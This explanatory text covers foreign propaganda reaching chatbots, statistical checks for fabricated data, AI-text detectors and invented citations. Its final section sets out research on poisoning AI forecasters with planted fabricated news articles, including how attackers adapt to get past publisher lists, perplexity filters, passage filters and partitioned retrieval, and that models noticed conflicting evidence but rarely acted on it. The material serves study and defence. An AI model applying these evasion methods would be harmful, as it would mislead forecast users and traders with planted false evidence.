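In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, asking about each one neutrally and then with a question that assumed it was true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They left the claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

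The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as false ones. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted the answer as a failure, and a reader in a hurry would probably miss the caveat.

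The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different source, a Russian group under EU sanctions called the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the group's claims, another 31% used its narratives without saying where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

The highest rates come from a test that deliberately looked for data voids, reported in the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but Mistral presented the claim as true more often. It did so in 48% of the answers that repeated a claim, compared with 28% for Claude, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers.

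One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, which means the reports were not independent. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer in eight attempts, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the number with those sites in the search results fell from 30 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), though 34 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect. One possible explanation is that other sites had already copied the claims, so Claude could still find them after the known sites were blocked.

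All these tests used questions written to make the chatbots give wrong answers, and Google told NPR that such queries are rare in normal use. The American Sunlight Project has tried to estimate how often ordinary users are affected. It multiplied the number of people in the EU who use chatbots for news by the share of searches about Ukraine and the average number of questions per visit. It then assumed that 18% of the answers were "Russian-influenced", which gave about 504,000 such answers a month.

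The group calls this estimate conservative because it counts only one visit per person per month. But the 18% comes from an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, reported in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), in which some questions were deliberately biased or malicious. Ordinary users' questions might produce a much lower rate. An answer can also draw on Russian state media without repeating anything false, so the estimate doesn't show how many people were misled.

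In a recent NDR test, chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries. The low number of direct citations is reassuring, but a Pravda claim that has passed through Telegram, a news site and an encyclopedia entry may reach the chatbot attributed to a respectable source.

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, because both may find the same page. Alyukov and colleagues saw several chatbots support the same falsehoods when asked the same questions. One defence, covered in the section on AI forecasters, is to split the articles among separate runs so that one planted page can't reach all of them. A forecaster using an ordinary chatbot can ask for the sources behind each answer and count how many separate origins they have.

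## Examining text and data for signs of fabrication

A forecaster can sometimes catch a false source without tracing its origin or comparing it with other sources, because the item itself contains an impossible number or cites a paper that doesn't exist. Most of these checks take little effort, but they detect errors, and most errors are honest mistakes. Detectors of AI-written text are less useful, because both people and language models write true and false articles.

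### Averages that are arithmetically impossible

The *GRIM test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated a product in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so either the average or the number of people is wrong.

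With 28 whole-number answers, an average rounded to two decimals can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so a made-up average fails the test 72% of the time. If someone made up three such averages, at least one would fail 98% of the time. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't detect a made-up one.

A failure often has an innocent explanation. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 answers could add up to 140, which gives a mean of 5.19. If each rating is itself the average of three questions, there are 84 answers, and a total of 436 also gives 5.19. The author may also have mistyped a digit. The reader should therefore ask how many people answered and how the author calculated the score.

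*GRIMMER basics*, part of the documentation for the software package scrutiny, describes an extension called GRIMMER, which the package can run. GRIMMER also checks the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Suppose ten whole-number answers average 3.5, so they add up to 35. The standard deviation depends on the sum of their squares, which must be a whole number. Here that sum must also be odd, because 35 is odd and squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even. A sum of 131 gives a standard deviation of 0.97, and the next possible sum, 133, gives 1.08, so a reported value of 1.00 is impossible.

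### Patterns in a full dataset

**Too little variation.** People who invent repeated measurements may make them too similar. Suppose five polls each interview 560 random voters in a race where the leader's support stays at 50%. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so all five would fall within one point of each other only about 0.3% of the time. Honest pollsters can still get results this close, because many adjust their samples to match past votes, which removes some of the variation. A reader who looks through hundreds of honest sets of polls may also find one this close by luck.

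Two identical rows in survey data need an explanation if their answers vary from question to question, as does a block of rows that appears twice in the same order. If 400 people answered ten questions on a five-point scale at random, the chance of even one matching pair would be under 1%. Real people don't answer at random, and several may tick the middle option every time, so two identical rows of 3s mean little. Fabrication is one possible cause of duplicates, but someone may also have submitted the form twice, or an analyst may have merged two files that overlapped.

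**Digit patterns.** In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, such as town populations, about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. It doesn't apply to figures in a narrow range (the heights of adults in centimetres nearly all begin with 1) or to figures that people choose, such as prices. Last digits from a precise instrument should be about equally common. People prefer round numbers when they estimate, so an excess of final zeros and fives is normal in a survey about working hours but suspicious in a log of sensor readings.

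Each of these tests has a false-alarm rate, which the reader sets by choosing a threshold. At the usual 5% threshold, someone who runs 20 independent tests on honest data has a 64% chance of at least one alarm. It is better to choose a few tests beforehand and use a stricter threshold. In a very large dataset, even a tiny, harmless departure from Benford's law will trigger an alarm, so the size of the departure matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

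A fabricator may make each figure plausible but get the relations between them wrong. In the fake Los Angeles poll, about 16% of respondents had supposedly voted for Pratt, and about 85% of those now supported Bass. That group gave Bass about 13.6 points and Raman at most 2.4. It therefore accounted for at least 11 points of Bass's lead of nearly 12, so the other respondents must have split almost evenly between Bass and Raman. A reader could have checked that split against the primary results and genuine polls.

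A mismatch would have raised suspicion but not proved the poll was fabricated. The Pratt group would have had only about 90 people, so even in a genuine poll the 85% could have been off by 7 points. Some people also misremember how they voted.

### The paper on AI and materials discovery

These tests would have helped little with the 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student who claimed that an AI tool had led a company's researchers to produce 44% more new materials. GRIM can't detect errors in averages over more than 1,000 researchers. The company's records were supposedly confidential, so readers had no data to search for duplicate rows.

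The paper impressed people who knew the field. According to Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*, it had "floored" professors, and MIT had promoted it. Toner-Rodgers submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and Stanford notes that *The Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* cited it.

Critics asked whether the study could have happened as described. A student early in his doctorate had apparently obtained detailed records from a large company that the paper didn't name. The company had supposedly tracked the output of a thousand scientists before and after it introduced the tool. The results were unusually neat, with large gains in materials, patents and products. Critics who knew materials science also doubted the paper's measure of how new each material was. The measure compared atomic structures, which would be hard to do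 consistently across the different kinds of material the company supposedly made.

Each of these features has an innocent explanation. Companies often insist on anonymity in return for data, students sometimes have good contacts, and some tools really do work well. They were reasons to check the paper, and a reader could have done so in several ways before MIT said anything:

- Ask Toner-Rodgers, or the professors he thanked, whether anyone else had spoken to the company or seen its agreement to share data. This traces the data to whoever collected it.
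- List the American companies that employ more than 1,000 researchers in materials, which can't be a long list, and ask them.
- Look for the 39% rise in patent filings in public records. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, and a large company's other patents could hide the rise, so finding nothing would have been only modest evidence against the paper.
- Ask a materials scientist to read it. Praise from economists was weak evidence about the data unless they had seen the data.

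Daron Acemoglu and David Autor took their concerns about Toner-Rodgers's paper to MIT, which reviewed it in early February 2025. MIT did not tell the public until 16 May, so outsiders kept citing the paper for about three months while the university investigated it. MIT also asked the preprint site arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Only an author can request a withdrawal there, and Toner-Rodgers had not done so, although MIT had directed him to.

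During those months, someone forecasting AI's effect on science didn't have to decide whether the paper's data were real. If there was a 20% chance that somebody had invented the data to support the claim, the paper's likelihood ratio could not exceed 5, however impressive its results.

### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector can wrongly flag text that a person wrote (a false alarm) or pass text that a language model wrote (a miss). False-alarm rates vary widely between products. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which summarises a University of Chicago study, reports that open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human text, while the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors. Results can be worse in less common languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh.

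Web pages from before 2022 are a good test of false alarms, because hardly anyone was publishing AI text then. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 such pages, and it flagged two. They set a free version to flag 1% of human text in benchmark tests, but it flagged 4.5% of real English web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The free version's false alarms clustered on particular websites, so it may have been reacting to page templates.

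A detector with few false alarms can still miss many AI-rewritten texts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 abstracts. But it missed from 26.5% (social sciences) to 45.2% (health sciences) of the abstracts that language models had rewritten. The miss rate depended strongly on which version of a model rewrote the abstract.

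*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts and found no errors. This is compatible with the earlier result because the AI texts in this second test were wholly machine-written, whereas a rewritten abstract may keep much of its human author's wording. Also, a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would classify 200 texts without a mistake about 5% of the time.

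Detectors can become less accurate as new language models are released. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) trained classifiers on two public collections and tested them on models released later. The best classifier from one collection missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but only 0.4% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best classifier from the other collection missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts.

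The classifiers had partly learned quirks of their training data. One relied heavily on the number of paragraphs, because the human texts in its data tended to have more. Among 10,000 test texts, it flagged 98% of the AI texts but also 74% of the human ones (2,753 of 3,720), so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. It still placed seventh in a public contest, where the scoring gave little sign of this problem. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates instead of a single accuracy score.

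Much text is neither wholly human nor wholly machine-written, and detectors disagree about it. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Both tools can return a "mixed" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on essays from before ChatGPT and found few false alarms, but many more when mixed verdicts counted as AI. Epoch AI counts a mixed verdict on AI text as a miss, while the study of rewritten abstracts counted any verdict except "fully human-written" as a detection, so their error rates aren't comparable.

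A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Visokay and colleagues found that the commercial version of Pangram missed 36% of the AI texts that the free version had missed, but only 4% of those the free version had caught. The same company makes both, and they may share training data.

### Why AI authorship is weak evidence of falsehood

By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to Visokay and colleagues. The figure was about 12% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. Many of the articles that used AI are presumably accurate.

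Evidence of AI use is uncertain because detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human-written.

Suppose the article about the regulator comes from a little-known site, and the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody planted it. Suppose also that 90% of planted articles and 50% of genuine new articles on such sites are AI-written. Even a perfect detector's flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, raising the probability that the article was planted from 20% to 31%. If only 9% of genuine articles were AI-written, the ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to 71%. AI writing is therefore stronger evidence of planting on a site whose writers rarely use AI.

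An AI-text detector doesn't help when someone has changed one fact in a genuine article, because a person wrote nearly all of the text. It also can't detect whether a human writer is lying.

Detectors of synthetic images, audio and video look for traces that generators leave behind. They may miss the output of a new generator that leaves different traces, and the compression that social platforms apply can obscure the traces they do recognize. Even a correct result doesn't establish whether a story is true. An honest site may illustrate a true story with an AI-generated picture, and a real photograph of a raid on one company can carry a caption naming another. A detector of synthetic images would miss that false caption, which a search for earlier copies of the photograph would expose.

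### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and authors copy the citations without looking them up. An invented reference is easy to check, unlike a false claim. A reader can search for the exact title, open the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), and compare the authors, year and journal with those in the citation.

Invented references are becoming more common. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. The share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz told HealthDay that 18 of the 30 references in one paper were fake, and he told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers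 remained uncorrected. In language processing, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 20 papers with invented references at ACL conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much higher numbers with a different method. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always made some titles impossible to find, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models came into use. They estimated 146,932 invented references in these collections for 2025.

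Both audits cover PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, but their results differ sharply. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references there in August 2025 alone, twice the 4,046 that Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier, and used automated filters and some manual checks to remove false positives. According to Practical Neurology, the team measured how often its flags were right but not how many invented references it missed, so its total is probably too low. Zhao's estimate could be too high if titles have become harder to find for reasons other than fabrication, such as authors citing more very recent papers.

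Individual flags need checking by hand. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers began with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. One had a real title and the right conference but entirely wrong authors, so a search for the title alone would have missed it. Searches can also fail for technical reasons. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* audited references that five language models gave in answers about orthodontics. Counting failed database requests as missing papers raised the apparent fabrication rate from 74.2% to 89.8%.

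*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
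| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

A flag from any of these tools is weak evidence, and one from HalRef is no evidence. A pass is stronger evidence. RefChecker passed only one bad reference and 35 good ones, so a pass divides the odds that a reference is bad by about 16. A reader can use RefChecker to clear about half of the good references and check all the other references by hand. These figures are rough because the test was small and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document.

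An invented reference means that the author didn't check that source, but it doesn't prove that the paper's data are false. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. A forecaster should drop any claim that depends on one and check the paper's other claims more closely. Publication in a journal is little reassurance, since 85.3% of the untraceable references that Zhao and colleagues followed from biology preprints remained in the published versions.

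### When the fabricator knows the tests

All these checks work best on people who don't expect them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody invented the 28 ratings, and that honest authors fail GRIM 5% of the time because of typing errors and skipped questions. Fabricators fail it 72% of the time if they don't know the test, and never if they do.

| Fabricators who know the test | Chance of invention after a fail | Chance of invention after a pass |
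|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 7% |
| Half | 64% | 14% |
| 95% | 15% | 20% |

Once nearly all fabricators know a test for fabrication, passing it is no evidence that data are genuine. Failing it is then weak evidence that they are, because most of the people who still fail are honest.

Other checks weaken in the same way. A fabricator who cites real papers that don't support the claim gets past every reference checker, and only a reader who opens the papers will notice. The study of lightly edited abstracts also found that Pangram and GPTZero missed nearly all AI text once someone reworked it to sound human.

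Asking for the raw data makes fabrication harder, because invented rows have to pass many tests at once, including some the reader thinks of only after seeing the data. An honest author may have to refuse for privacy reasons. The reader can then check the claim against records the author doesn't control, such as patent filings or election results.

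## Protecting AI forecasters from fabricated news

An AI forecaster doesn't normally trace a claim to its source or ask for raw data before it gives a probability. In two 2026 preprints, Lu and Yukuan Zhang, and separately Zhang and Stadie, measured the effect of fabricating one of the articles a forecaster reads. They also tested several defences, and each one either was easy to get around or discarded a lot of genuine news.

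### How a forecasting system uses the news

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that works in four stages:

1. Ten AI agents research the question separately. Each agent chooses its own searches and uses what it finds to decide what to look for next.
2. Each agent gives a probability and its reasons.
3. A supervisor, which is also a language model, looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs more searches to settle them. It then makes its own forecast and rates its confidence. The system uses that forecast if the rating is "high" and the agents' average if it isn't.
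4. A formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. For example, it turns 70% into 81%.

The formula exaggerates whatever the agents concluded, so it also exaggerates the effect of a false article. xAI's system is simpler. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that the system averages eight forecasts from Grok, which can search the web and posts on X.

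AI forecasters are accurate enough that people may act on their forecasts. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on a public test of real questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

AI forecasters also rely on news for their accuracy. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it (lower is better). An operator who turned search off to avoid fabricated news would therefore get much less accurate forecasts.

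### Tests on small open models

Lu and Zhang built three forecasters from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, the forecasters could read only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. They used the collection date because the dates printed on the articles ranged from 1995 to 2029.

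The researchers used a language model to write the fabricated articles, then added them to their private archive. Each article supported a chosen answer without mentioning the question or any forecast. Among forecasts that initially favored the opposite answer, one article moved 56% across the 50% mark, three moved 70%, five moved 74% and ten moved 89%.

Some of these forecasts would have changed without fabricated articles. Language models' answers vary between runs, and about 12% of forecasts switched between "no" and "yes" when the researchers reran the system. Adding five neutral articles, which gave both sides equal weight, moved 30% of the "no" forecasts to "yes". The slant of the five fabricated articles therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 points. Lu and Zhang don't report a test with one neutral article, but if one has no more effect than five, at least 26 of the 56 points came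 from the false content.

The publisher's name made almost no difference. Five articles moved the average forecast by 21.5 percentage points when attributed to major wire services and by 21.2 points when attributed to obscure sites.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't help either. One forecaster was told to rely on base rates and distrust single-source reports. It was more accurate on genuine news, but five fabricated articles still moved 77% of its "no" forecasts. It kept at most five articles per question, choosing those with the highest relevance ratings. The fabricated articles averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because the attacker had written them for the question. On average, 3.7 of the articles it kept were fabricated.

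The three forecasters were weak. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", and answering 15% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of them achieved. Two of them did better without news. A better forecaster might have resisted the articles, so the result needed to be tested on stronger models.

### Tests on frontier models

Zhang and Stadie tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions. They separately measured how often a system finds a fabricated article and what it does after reading one.

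The article was placed at the top of five news passages to measure the effect of reading it. It reversed 82% of the opposing forecasts on stocks and 74% of those on prediction markets. The rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economics and 51% for sports. A second run without the article reversed 17% of the stock forecasts, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

They also tested whether any new article would have the same effect. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions about stocks, while the fabricated one changed 64%. On prediction markets, the figures were 17% and 52%. But the genuine articles weren't chosen to argue for one side. A true report of an equally dramatic event might well have changed as many forecasts, and those changes would have been justified. The models' mistake was to treat an unconfirmed event as though it had happened.

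In one test, a copy of xAI's system predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. The researchers then added an invented report that the Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion. The system found the report in its own search and predicted a fall of 2.4%. Seven of its eight internal forecasts were for a rise before the report was added, and seven were for a fall afterwards, so averaging them gave no protection.

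### How often the systems found the article

Simple forecasters that searched once usually missed the planted article. Four search methods found it in 2% to 4% of runs on stock questions, and a fifth, which combined keyword matching with search by meaning, found it in 15%. The copies of the AIA Forecaster and xAI's system found it in 88% and 90% of runs. Several agents searching in different ways will usually find what one search misses, including a planted article.

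The next table gives the reversal rates when each system did its own searching. The single-search column uses the best of the five search methods.

| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster copy | xAI system copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economics | 30% | 46% | 57% |

Most of the single-search figure for stocks is noise, because about 20% of the single search's opposing forecasts reversed even when it hadn't found the article. Once the AIA copy had the article, it reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts, compared with 80% for a single search using the same models. Each of the AIA copy's agents reads about 22 passages, so one article carries less weight. With Grok 4.20 as the model, this advantage disappeared and the AIA copy reversed 96%.

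The effect was also smaller for questions about the more distant future. When given the article, the single-search forecasters reversed 72% of opposing forecasts about stock prices a week ahead, but 54% of those about prices 30 days ahead.

Zhang and Stadie built both copies from the developers' published descriptions. They replaced web search with a search of archives holding about 2,900 to 4,500 passages, and left out live web access, xAI's search of X and the ability to run code. The real AIA Forecaster also uses an internal collection of high-quality news. Stadie also co-wrote the AIA report, so he presumably knew that system well, but the copy may still behave differently.

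On the real web, a planted article would compete with far more pages, so 90% may be too high. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters searched millions of articles and still found 84% of the fabricated ones, so the high rate isn't simply a result of using a small archive. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI research agents, which often rely on a few pages that ordinary users can edit, even when they appear to search widely. Nobody in either forecasting study published a fabricated article to test a live system, for obvious ethical reasons.

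### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

Attacks did not make forecasts worse on Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, so an operator might miss one by tracking accuracy alone. The table shows how often the single-search forecasters predicted the right direction.

| | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Article's direction was wrong (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Article's direction was right (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
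| All questions | 48% | 52% |

The attacker had to choose a direction in advance and was right about half the time, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out and the operator's report showed nothing unusual. But the forecasts now matched the attacker's guesses, so anyone trading on them would have been making the attacker's bets.

The original forecasts were no better than a coin toss, so they had no accuracy to lose. An attack on a skilled forecaster would probably worsen its average score, unless the attacker happened to push towards answers that were usually right. In Lu and Zhang's results, five articles arguing for "yes" worsened one forecaster's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.432, because most questions resolved "no". Five articles arguing for "no" improved it slightly, to 0.177. An operator watching the score would have noticed the first attack but might have seen the second only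 as a small improvement.

Accuracy is also a slow alarm, because the operator can't calculate it until the questions resolve.

### How well models recognise fabricated articles

Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The models couldn't look anything up, so they had trouble telling surprising real news from invented news.

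Suppose that 1 passage in 100 is fabricated and the model checks 10,000 of them.

| | Fabricated (100) | Genuine (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 4,554 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 5,346 |

Only 98 of the 4,652 flagged passages are fabricated, so a flag raises the probability of fabrication from 1% to about 2%, which is hardly a reason to discard an article. An unflagged passage has only a 0.04% chance of being fabricated, so the check is more useful for identifying genuine articles than fabricated ones. But it leaves only a little over half of the genuine news unflagged.

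GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 92% of fabricated passages and 20% of genuine ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 100% of fabricated passages and 68% of genuine ones. With GLM, about 4% of the flagged passages in this example would be fabricated.

The models did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated. They identified the fabricated passage 94% of the time. A real forecaster doesn't get that hint, but the result suggests that comparing passages with one another works better than judging each one alone.

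### Noticing a problem without acting on it

The forecasting prompt warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable and told them to weigh it critically, but they questioned whether the fabricated event was real in only 4% to 6% of their written explanations. The AIA supervisor did better, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage.

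These doubts seldom affected the result. The supervisor's forecast replaced the agents' average in 10 of 300 runs, because the system requires high confidence to make that change. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the fabricated article.

Letting the supervisor take over more often could make the forecasts worse. Alur and colleagues found that a language model that combined the agents' forecasts without doing more research was less accurate than a simple average of those forecasts, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A rule that applies only to events with a single source would be safer, but it still needs testing.

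Zhang and Stadie also gave models two fabricated articles that argued in opposite directions. A cautious forecaster would have predicted little change in the share price. With no fabricated articles, 68% of forecasts predicted a change too small for a trader to act on. That share fell to 30% with one fabricated article and was 31% with both. The explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 expressed uncertainty about the direction.

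For example, one model read two invented news stories, one about a large supply contract between Texas Instruments and Apple and the other about a government lawsuit against Texas Instruments. It forecast a rise of 4% when the contract story came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit story came first. Order usually had a smaller effect than this, and the content of the articles mattered more than their order.

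The prompt may partly explain this, since it required a single number and did not allow the model to refuse. But the model could have complied by giving a number close to zero.

Older models show a similar gap when they give advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) mixed misleading documents into conversations about topics such as health and finance. Of four small models, the one that acknowledged contradictions most often (51% of the time) also gave dangerous recommendations most often (67%), while the one that acknowledged them least often (12%) gave dangerous recommendations least often (18%). Prompts that invited the models to express uncertainty made them mention contradictions more often, but made only some of the models safer. The automated grader greatly overestimated the danger, so the percentages are unreliable, but human graders confirmed that acknowledging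 a contradiction didn't make the advice safe.

An operator should therefore have the program around the model detect the problem and control what happens next, rather than rely on a prompt such as "be careful with single-source reports".

### Five defences and how attackers get around them

The table shows reversal rates. The rows use different models, questions and numbers of articles, so they can't be compared with one another.

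| Defence | Study | Undefended | Defended | After the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher list | Lu and Zhang | 74% | 14% | 77% |
| Perplexity filter | Lu and Zhang | 74% | Filter removed every article | 67% |
| Passage filter | Zhang and Stadie | 74% | 23% | 32% |
| Partitioned retrieval | Zhang and Stadie | 82% | 14% | 38% |
| Passage filter and partitioned retrieval | Zhang and Stadie | 33% | 11% | 18% |

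**Publisher lists.** Lu and Zhang kept only articles from the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive. This blocked articles from unknown sites without making forecasts on genuine news less accurate. However, the filter checked a publisher name that the attacker could fill in, so the attack worked again once the articles claimed to come from a listed publisher. An operator should instead check the web domain that served the article, or a digital signature.

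A false story can also arrive through a genuine channel. In an example Zhang and Stadie cite, the GlobeNewswire service distributed a fake press release in 2021 about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015, Avon's shares rose 20% after someone filed a false takeover offer on EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings. A list of trusted sources should therefore exclude paid press releases or treat them as claims by whoever submitted them. Strict lists also exclude small local outlets, which may be the only ones covering a local question.

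**Perplexity filters.** Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text, and it tends to be low for text that a model wrote. Lu and Zhang set their filter to discard 5% of genuine articles, and it caught every fabricated one. After they slightly changed how they generated the fabricated articles, it caught only 31%.

Newer models may get past such filters without any change. Zhang and Stadie ran a related detector on 230 draft articles about prediction-market questions, and 226 fell within the normal range for genuine news, even though they had not tried to choose articles that would pass.

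**Passage filters** use a model to judge each passage separately and remove those it classifies as fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the filter removed nearly all the invented articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the new genuine articles the researchers added. With no attack, it changed 27% of decisions, but rerunning the undefended system changed 18%, so the filter was responsible for about 9 percentage points. Only 37% of the original confident forecasts remained confident and on the same side.

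The filter is also nearly useless against genuine articles with one altered fact. It removed 35% of them, about the same as its rate for genuine passages. These altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, fewer than wholly invented articles did, so the filter still reduces the damage an attacker can do.

Microsoft and NVIDIA offer tools that screen retrieved text, but mainly for hidden instructions to the model, sensitive data or irrelevant material. A fabricated news story contains none of these. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) notes that an agent may reject a planted instruction and still use planted evidence.

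**Partitioned retrieval.** *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes splitting retrieved passages into groups, answering the question separately from each group and combining the answers. Zhang and Stadie adapted this idea by splitting the whole archive, rather than the retrieved passages, into eight parts. Eight runs each searched one part, and the system reported the median forecast. Each article is in only one part, so it can influence only one of the eight runs.

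Copies can reach more of them. If an attacker's copies land in the parts at random, each copy has a 7/8 chance of missing a particular part. The average number of parts that contain at least one of *k* copies is:

parts reached = 8 × (1 − (7/8)ᵏ)

| Copies | Parts reached, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 7.1 |

The attacker needs to influence about half of the runs to move the median. With the archive split into 8 parts, four copies of a fabricated article land in four different parts 41% of the time, which leaves the median halfway between an affected forecast and an unaffected one. Splitting the archive into 16 parts raises the number of copies needed to reach half of the parts from about 5 to about 11. The larger split doubles the operator's costs but adds little work for the attacker.

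These are upper limits, because a run may not find the copy in its partition. In the tests, four differently written articles reached an average of 2.9 of the eight runs, enough to raise the reversal rate from 15% to 38%, about as high as without partitions.

Partitioning also reduced the system's response to a new genuine article by about a third, because a genuine exclusive also appears in only one part. With no attack, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, while rerunning the undefended system changed 9%.

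Only an operator who controls the archive can split it in advance, but a system that searches the open web could split the articles after retrieving them. Zhang and Stadie are therefore too pessimistic in concluding that such systems have to rely on the filter alone. Lu and Zhang searched first, then made a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no articles, and took the median. This method cut the effect of one fabricated article from 56% to 18% and made forecasts on genuine news more accurate. With five fabricated articles, 52% of opposing forecasts still moved, because the fabricated articles often outnumbered the genuine ones.

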